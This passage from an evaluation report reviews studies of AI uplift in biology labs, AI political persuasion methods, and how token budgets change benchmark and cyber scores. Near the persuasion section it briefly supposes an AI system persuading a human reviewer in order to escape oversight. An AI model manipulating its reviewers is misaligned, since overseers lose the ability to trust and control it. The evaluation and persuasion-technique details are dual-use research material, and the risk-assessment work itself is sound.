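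The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless laboratory virus and measuring RNA. Staff told them the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

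The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the lower rates that actually occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the main result is a poor guide to whether AI helps, but it's good evidence that the work is hard, since more than nine in ten people in both groups failed despite having a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to try.

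The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of its members succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The exception was finishing the DNA assembly, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

### What the estimate of 1.4 leaves open

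Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

If 20% of novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate of 1.42 implies that 28% would complete it with AI, and the ends of the interval imply 15% and 52%. The data are compatible with slight harm and with more than a doubling, but a tripling is unlikely. The upper end matters most for safety, so a tester can't treat 1.42 as a ceiling.

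Making a virus requires success at every stage, but the gains at each stage don't multiply when help is strong on one task and absent on another. The same statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.32 on completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas multiplying 1.42 across three stages would give almost 3.

The interval also applies only to the trial's conditions, which were novices using mid-2025 models in ordinary chat products. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst case, or as an estimate for AI with better interfaces or links to laboratory automation. Luca Righetti, a co-author, writes in a post for METR (2026) that outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a model more useful, so a trial run soon after release would miss them. He still considers the result informative, because it surprised most experts and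 led several people to lower their estimates of current risk.

### Larger gains at a computer

The gains are much larger for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

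The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and has a similar result for planning. Non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds ratios look larger than ratios of success rates. If one in five people had succeeded without AI, 54% would have succeeded with it, or 2.7 times as many. That ratio is still about twice the central estimate from the laboratory trial.

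Tools account for some of the progress on such work. With web search and biology software, models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, even when the instructions did not name them. UK AISI estimates that this could cut design work from weeks to days, though the models still struggled to complete a design alone. It published a comparison of better and worse scaffolds for cyber, where two weeks of work on the scaffold raised scores by nearly 10 points, but not for biology.

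Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that gives one group a plain chatbot and another an agent with tools. The closest evidence is *Same Biology, Different Scores* (2026), which tested models without people. It introduced pairs of tasks with the same scientific content, where only one task in each pair required the model to run code. Some models scored near the top on the task without code and near zero on the one with it. Code tools could also make results worse on tasks that relied on reasoning. There were only two pairs of matched tasks, but these preliminary results suggest that adding a tool can hide a model's knowledge as well as extend it.

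Agents might also help by doing a whole task themselves. In the computer-based study of novices, models working alone often beat the novices who used them, so the novices failed to draw out some of the models' ability in conversation. An agent would avoid that loss, but only on tasks that can be done entirely on a computer.

### Slow work at the bench

A hacking agent learns within seconds whether an attack worked, and in the Princeton experiment \$36 paid for as many as 33 attempts. Laboratory work allows far fewer attempts. Cells take time to grow, a test of a DNA sample took up to a day in the trial, and a failed experiment often doesn't show which step went wrong. If a novice had a 10% chance of success per attempt and each attempt took a week, eight weeks would give a 57% chance of at least one success. Thirty-three attempts would give a 97% chance but take nearly eight months. Running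 attempts side by side saves time only if they don't all contain the same mistake.

Much of the skill is also hard to put into text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique than to follow a description of it. The seven outside experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

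The trial also left out work that a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so novices would probably succeed less often in a real attack than they did in the trial.

Better guidance could still shorten the work by reducing wasted attempts, even without speeding up the biology. In cell culture, the AI group had a six-day lead and made fewer attempts. Models have also become better at judging photographs of experiments, and UK AISI first saw them beat experts at this in mid-2025. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, but Hong and colleagues found no link between uploads and success in cell culture, or between heavier AI use and success. By contrast, UK AISI reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they consulted the model more. It gives no figures, and people whose experiments are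 going well may have more to ask about.

The physical barrier offers less protection against people who already have laboratory skills. OpenAI's outside experts expected ChatGPT agent to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because they can do the bench work and spot bad advice. The trial did not include such people, and Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run.

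Automation could remove more of the barrier, because a novice could give a robot written instructions instead of doing the lab work by hand. Davidson and colleagues' survey cites a 2023 chemistry experiment in which other researchers connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot. If robots did this work, access to them would matter more than skill, and suppliers can check who their customers are.

Specialised models might fix the failure that held back the AI group in the DNA task. Hong and colleagues point to Biomni Lab, a newer biology system that makes fewer errors in sequence analysis. But specialising does not always raise dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a life-science model that was not specifically trained on virology and scored below the general GPT-5.5 Pro on tests related to biological threats. The choice of training data made that difference,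 and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose what further data to train it on.

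## Prompting and training for persuasion

Persuasion researchers can measure a model's effect on people directly, whereas biology researchers have to use harmless stand-ins because they can't ethically test whether a model helps someone make a weapon. Persuasion researchers ask people for their opinion on an issue, let them talk to a model that argues for one side, and ask again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large enough scale to compare prompting, training and model size. The preprint appeared in July 2025, and *Science* published a revised version that December. Telling a model to argue with facts, which any user can do, increased its effect by about a quarter. More elaborate methods added about as much to open-weight models and little to commercial ones.

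### Measuring a change of opinion

The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with UK adults from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with a model instructed to argue for a set position. Conversations averaged 7 rounds and 9 minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means people who talked to the model ended up 10 points closer to its side than people in the control group, after adjusting for their initial ratings.

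The experiments covered 707 issue positions and 19 models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The 76,977 participants came from only 42,357 different accounts, so many people were counted more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues gave most of the open-weight models the same general chat training, so that differences between them would mostly reflect size. They used the commercial models as released.

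### What each change added

The changes they tested differ a lot in how much work they take:

- *Prompts.* A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Seven others gave it a strategy, such as storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, or presenting plenty of facts and evidence.
- *Fine-tuning.* Open-weight models trained on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.
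- *A reward model.* This was a copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one to send.
- *Personalisation.* The system received the listener's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party.

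The table gives the gain from each, in points, along with the gain from ten times more training compute.

| Change | Effect before | Points added (95% interval) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 10.6 | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 15% |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) | 6% |
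| Fine-tuning, open-weight models | 7.3 | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) | 4% |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 8.3 | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 27% |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | 5% |

The two methods that worked best leave the persuading model's weights unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues class the reward model as post-training, but it only chooses among answers, as METR's reward model did with GPT-4's proposed actions. Fine-tuning, the only method that changed the persuading model itself, had no reliable effect.

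Some strategies did worse than the basic prompt. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks about and listens to the other person's views, was 1.5 points less persuasive. The information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight in three of the four sets of conversations, and a prompt modelled on parliamentary debate did better in the fourth.

Putting the model in a conversation increased its persuasive effect more than any of these prompts did. GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.9 points more in conversation than with a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 by 3.6 points more. A test of only written messages would have missed about a third of the effect.

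The gains overlap to some extent. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the AI model, prompt, personalisation and training. The measured effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Part of that difference comes from choosing a better AI model, so someone improving a model they already had could not expect the whole gain.

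### Where 51% and 27% come from

The paper's abstract reports that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. The 51% is for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose persuasive effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points with the reward model. The 27% is an average over all the models, from 8.34 points with the basic prompt to 10.60 with the information prompt.

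The reward model and a good prompt produced nearly equal gains in points, 2.32 and 2.29, although these percentages make the reward model look about twice as useful. The reward model's largest percentage comes from the model with the lowest starting effect. On commercial models the prompt was clearly better. In the third experiment, the reward model added between 0.3 and 1.3 points to each of four commercial models, while the information prompt put them 1.9 to 5.0 points ahead of their average under the other prompts. That average includes the prompts that did harm, so the comparison somewhat overstates the information prompt's advantage.

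Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variety to choose from. They also think their reward model could have done better choosing between replies written under different prompts.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says that fine-tuning can make even tiny, easily obtained models as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. With the reward model, the small Llama did slightly better than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment. But the small Llama only wrote the replies, and a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o chose which ones to send.

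An attacker who copied this method would need OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI could refuse the job. The attacker could presumably train an open-weight model as the judge instead, though the study didn't test one. Either approach would require tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which are expensive to collect. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, prohibits sharing transcripts from a later study, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

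### Converting points into training compute

Because the experiments also measured the effect of model size, the gains can be converted into compute-equivalent gains, the multiple of training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If persuasion rises by *s* points for every tenfold increase in compute, a method that adds Δ points is equivalent to

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{\Delta/s}$$

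With *s* at 1.59, the reward model's gain of 2.32 points on open-weight models is equivalent to using about 29 times the compute (10^1.46). Its gain of 0.63 points on commercial models is equivalent to using about 2.5 times the compute.

The slope of 1.59 comes from all the models together. Among the open-weight models with identical chat training, the slope was 1.83, so the same number of points corresponds to less compute.

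| Gain | Points | Compute multiple, slope 1.59 | Compute multiple, slope 1.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 | 29 | 19 |
| Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B only | 3.04 | 82 | 46 |
| Information prompt | 2.29 | 28 | 18 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

For the open-weight models, 19 is the better estimate because the steeper slope comes from models like them. It is still rough, since the interval around that slope, 1.42 to 2.25, gives multiples from 43 down to 11, without counting any uncertainty in the 2.32 points.

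The gain can also be estimated without a fitted line, by comparing the small Llama with a larger one. With the reward model, the small Llama had an effect of 8.97 points, compared with 7.64 for the plain 405-billion-parameter Llama, which took about 51 times as much compute to train. By the method Davidson and colleagues preferred, in which a small enhanced model beats a larger plain one, the gain is therefore equivalent to at least 51 times as much training compute, close to the 46 times estimated from the steeper slope. However, the enhanced system used GPT-4o as its judge, and GPT-4o took roughly as much compute to train as the large Llama, so much of the gain may come from GPT-4o.

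The 2.5 for commercial models is much less reliable. Among models that their developers had post-trained, the slope was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. At that slope, the 0.63-point gain would be equivalent to 93 times the compute. If the true slope were zero, no amount of compute would produce the same gain. The compute figures for these models are also outside estimates, since the companies don't publish them.

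Developers' own training seems to matter more than size for these models. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although both have the same estimated compute. Based on the pooled slope, a model would need about 160 times the compute to gain that much. Users got this improvement through an update, so a persuasion test of the August version would have been out of date within eight months. This is a stronger reason to repeat tests after updates than any technique outsiders could apply.

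### More claims, fewer of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. They used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Prompts that produced more claims also shifted opinions more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion.

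A search-enabled version of GPT-4o also checked whether the claims were accurate. This table shows results for the four commercial models from the third experiment, first with the other seven prompts and then with the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
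| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Every model made more claims under the information prompt, persuaded people more and was less accurate. But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Grok-3 made the most claims but persuaded less than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open-weight models, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added to persuasion. It must also have selected for something else, perhaps clearer or more relevant arguments.

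The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, and OpenAI's update to GPT-4o lowered it by 12.5 points. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not increase persuasion. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly rather than a cause of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. There is better evidence in the comparison across conditions, where, for a given total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive.

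If that is right, a campaign might be able to check its claims before sending them without making them much less persuasive, though it would have no reason to if it didn't care about accuracy.

### Against debaters and canvassers

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), used the best prompt from these experiments on newer models and compared the models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

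The AI systems were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For policy opinions, they were given the information prompt, and the main text describes no persuasion training, reward model or tools. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, and the debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | Lead of the AI models |
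|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

A single instruction, the information prompt, might account for half of the models' lead over elite debaters. The 2026 experiments didn't test the models with a plain prompt, but in 2025 the information prompt added 2.3 points on average, and probably more for the strongest models.

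The newer models also don't appear to be more persuasive than the older ones. Their average effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points, compared with 15.4 for GPT-4o with the information prompt in 2025. The issues and control groups differed, so this comparison can't establish a decline, but it is consistent with the flat slope among commercial models.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

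The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Normally it wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. Under the limits, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Shorter, slower replies differ in more ways than the number of claims, but this is stronger evidence for the information explanation than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers changed the AI's output directly. It also means a platform could remove much of the advantage by limiting message length and speed, if it knew which accounts were AI.

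In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI had a different prompt for this experiment, which told it to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Earlier work had found that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act, and that a model's effect on opinions may not predict its effect on behavior, so testers can't assume that the best prompt for one kind of persuasion is the best for another.

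### Whether a shift on a survey is dangerous

Turning a 13-point shift in a survey into a risk requires several more steps, and the experiments cover few of them.

Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted without really changing their opinions. The follow-ups suggest that this doesn't explain the whole effect, since some of it lasted, though most of it faded. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

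Participants in these studies were also paid, and in the 2026 study the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would choose to spend that long arguing about policy with a chatbot. If one adult in fifty did, a 12.9-point effect would move the population's average opinion by about 0.26 points, and by 0.04 points some months later. The 2.3 points from a better prompt would add about 0.05. Getting twice as many people to have the conversation would shift average opinion far more than any of the techniques in the 2025 study. But people may talk to the same chatbot every day, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

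Opinions on policy may be easier to change than votes. In a *Nature* study described in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), talking to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In the 2025 UK experiments, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points on average. The countries, models and prompts all differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

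Individuals can also change their views much more than the average. In the 2026 study, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That would matter in a close referendum if the conversations took place just before the vote.

The most worrying uses of persuasion are less like these tests. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams, and AI systems that influence the people responsible for checking them. A scammer needs one person to transfer money, and an AI system trying to escape oversight needs one reviewer to approve something they should refuse. Neither depends on the average opinion of thousands of strangers, and the persuader could keep trying with the same person for weeks. The donation experiment is the closest to these uses because it measured an action, but giving up to £1 to a well-known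 charity costs the giver little and harms nobody.

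## Larger token budgets across seven benchmarks

The experiments on hacking, biology and persuasion used different models, scaffolds and scoring rules, so their gains are hard to compare. In June 2026, Jessica McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a broader comparison, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models in one simple scaffold on tests of software, mathematics, expert knowledge and medicine, and added results from two cyber tests AISI had already run under similar rules. Larger token budgets helped a lot in cyber and mathematics but hardly at all in medicine. In software, the gain depended on how large the budget already was.

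### The shared set-up

| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Technical jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations, scored with doctors' rubrics | 100 | 10 million |
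| AISI's capture-the-flag suite | Short hacking exercises | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One long attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

The six models in the main experiment were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They all ran in a ReAct loop. They could run commands and Python code on the software and mathematics tasks but had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench. The cyber data cover a partly different set of models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

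McFadyen and colleagues combined three simple ways of using more computing power:

- *Larger budgets.* Each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens in the main experiment.
- *Compaction.* When the text in the model's context window passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary that the model wrote.
- *Repeated submission.* The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. Another model checked for repetition and ended the run if three or more answers in a row amounted to the same thing.

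These budgets are smaller than they sound, because an agent normally sends its whole record back to the model at every step, and the budget counts that text each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the agent fills the 130,000-token context window after 65 steps, and by then the model has processed about 4.3 million tokens in total. A budget of 10 million tokens would fill the window a little over twice.

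Every model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved each answer. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned), and a correct answer ended the run.

For each run *i*, the study records the final score *s* and the number of tokens *κ* the model had used when it first reached that score. The run then contributes

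$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < \kappa_i \\ s_i & \text{if } t \ge \kappa_i \end{cases}$$

and the average over all runs gives a curve of performance against tokens. For most of the benchmarks *s* is 1 if any of the submitted answers was correct, so the curve can never fall. The same rule applied without feedback, where the model had no way of knowing which of its answers was the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer instead, the scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not change.

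### Gains beyond the usual budget

The study's main table shows the gain from raising the token budget from the level other testers typically use to the study's own cap. The size of this increase varies widely between benchmarks, so the last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
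|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's score barely rose, but its gain per tenfold increase in budget is large because the study raised the budget by only 37%. The figure of 9 points per tenfold increase is rough, since the 1.3-point gain has a margin of error of about 1 point either way. The gain on FrontierMath is also uncertain. That benchmark has only 12 tasks, each worth 8 points, and the margin of error on its gain is 11 points.

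AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71. On the scale above, this is roughly 11 points per tenfold increase, though it counts tasks solved for the first time rather than average success. Cyber therefore seems to gain about as much from larger token budgets as mathematics and perhaps TerminalBench.

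AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a companion post to the June study, gives larger figures for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, and budgets of up to 5 million tokens improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%. These are almost certainly relative increases, because the total gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 tokens upwards was 11.9 points. Software scores reached about 66%, so a 25% relative increase would be about 13 points.

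The gains of 13 points and 1.3 points differ mainly because they are measured from different starting budgets. TerminalBench sets a separate time limit for each task, with a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 3.3 hours. The table uses 7.3 million tokens, the equivalent of the longest limit, as the usual budget, but the usual range starts at about 930,000. The 1.3 points therefore understate what a tester misses on most tasks by keeping to the ordinary time limits. On SWE-Bench Pro, a tester who already allows 16 million tokens gains almost nothing by allowing more.

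### Which curves were still rising

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each model was still improving when it reached the cap. They took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here *y* is the score at a given budget. A curve counted as flat if *g* was below 1 point, or a gain of less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the hacking exercises. On FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens.

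This test is sensitive because each model made 355 runs on the hacking exercises, so two late successes were enough to count as still improving. Passing it shows that a model was still gaining successes late in its token budget, but the model may have little left to gain from a larger one.

The curve on SWE-Bench Pro is flat for another reason. With feedback, only 0.3% of runs used up their 30 million tokens, while 31% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A larger cap could hardly have helped those runs. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a different approach might have, but the study didn't test one.

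### One long run or ten short ones

An attacker or tester can spend a token budget on one long run or split it among several independent ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalysing their recorded runs. For a budget of 10 million tokens, they checked whether one run had succeeded within 10 million, and whether any of ten runs had succeeded within 1 million each. The scores below are percentages at each benchmark's full cap.

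| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |

Splitting the token budget across several runs helped most on the two benchmarks without tools. On the other three, each run needs millions of tokens to make progress, so ten short runs do worse than one long run until the total budget is large. The newest models gained least from splitting. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

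The HealthBench gain is probably too high. An AI judge graded the answers, and in this comparison an answer succeeded if it scored above the median of 0.38. McFadyen and colleagues compared the judge with two stronger ones and found that it overrated 17% of answers by more than 0.2 and underrated a similar share. Ten runs count as a success if any one of them passes, so overrating tends to raise the success rate more than underrating lowers it, even if the errors cancel out on average, as they argue. If the errors were independent, there would be about an 84% chance that the judge overrated at least one of ten answers by more than 0.2. The errors tend to cluster on the same questions, which lowers that chance, but some of the 28-point gain may still come from the judge. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because its judge accepted only about one wrong answer in 2,000.

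The best way to split a token budget may be somewhere between one run and ten. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents on problems where a solution can always get a little better, such as packing irregular shapes into a small space. It scored them with Elo ratings, which chess uses to predict who will win. On the packing problem, with 100 million tokens in total, three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. On the usual chess scale, these leads mean winning about 82% and 89% of the time. After the first few compactions, long runs improved no faster than independent fresh attempts would have. Expert human contestants' results improved faster than independent attempts would have.

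Once a model has summarised its notes several times, starting again may work better than continuing. A tester who allows one very long run can therefore miss ability that a few medium-length runs would reveal. In the Princeton hacking experiment, restarting was also more useful than letting a weak model continue.

### Why extra tokens help some work more

McFadyen and colleagues think extra computing helps when an agent can use it to search, revise and check its own work. AISI's companion post adds that agents must be able to recover from their mistakes, which is easiest in code, cyber and mathematics. The feedback experiment partly tests this explanation. The table shows how many points repeated submission added after the first answer.

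| Benchmark | Added without feedback | Added with feedback | Answers needed for 90% of the gain, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 and 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 and 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 and 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 and 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 and 3 |

Results on TerminalBench and FrontierMath fit the explanation. On both, an agent can run its program or calculation and see whether it works, so being told that its answer is right should help it little. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether runs on these two benchmarks eventually succeeded.

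Models also improved with larger budgets on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools to check their answers, but most of that improvement came from submitting many short answers. Feedback nearly tripled the benefit, so the models were partly guessing while the grader checked their answers. A person asking a chatbot an expert question has no such grader. Even the 8.3-point gain from a larger budget without feedback overstates the benefit to that person, because it counts correct answers that the model may have abandoned.

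SWE-Bench Pro fits this pattern less well. Agents can run code there too, but their scores barely rose when they were given more than the usual budget, and feedback helped significantly. One possible reason is that the benchmark grades each change with its own tests, so an agent may write tests that its program passes and stop without discovering the fault. If so, an agent's own tests are useful only if they measure the same thing as the benchmark's.

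HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens failing to help, and feedback didn't help significantly there either. The feedback told the models how many points they had earned but not which of the doctors' criteria they had missed. That may be too little information to guide a revision, or the models may have lacked the medical knowledge.

A test outside AISI supports the explanation more directly. *AutoDataBench* (2026) measures how well agents write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. On 24 assignments, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The longer limit gave it time to run the other model on a draft, see how often that model succeeded, and adjust the difficulty. It could not have learned the success rate by reasoning alone. The comparison covers only one agent, but writing such tasks is part of AI research, so the result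 bears more directly on dangerous autonomy than most software tests do.

### Newer models use large budgets better

Newer models usually scored higher at every budget, and on some benchmarks they also gained more from each increase. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model does better than every older one and 0 if release date makes no difference.

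| Benchmark | Release date and score at the cap | Release date and gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag suite | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TerminalBench | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| FrontierMath | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| HealthBench | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The second column counts gains only from the point where a model begins to solve tasks. The tendency for newer models to gain more is strong in hacking, fairly strong on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and weak or absent elsewhere. The hacking data cover ten models and the other benchmarks cover six each, so only the hacking trend is hard to explain as chance.

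Newer models could use the extra tokens to solve harder tasks and to solve them more consistently. They also solved many tasks with fewer tokens, but this improvement was less consistent, and there was no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

AISI and Irregular found that models began to benefit from much larger token budgets on cyber tasks around November 2025. Earlier models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a wrong turn, so a larger budget mostly led to longer failed attempts. Later models could use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. A limit that was enough for one model can therefore be too low for its successor, and testers who keep the limit fixed to make scores comparable will underestimate the newer model by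 more. The later models had this ability at release, so testers could have found it then with larger budgets.

### How the budget changes cyber time horizons

AISI also converts its hacking results into time horizons. It uses the 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon that METR usually reports. AISI normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens.

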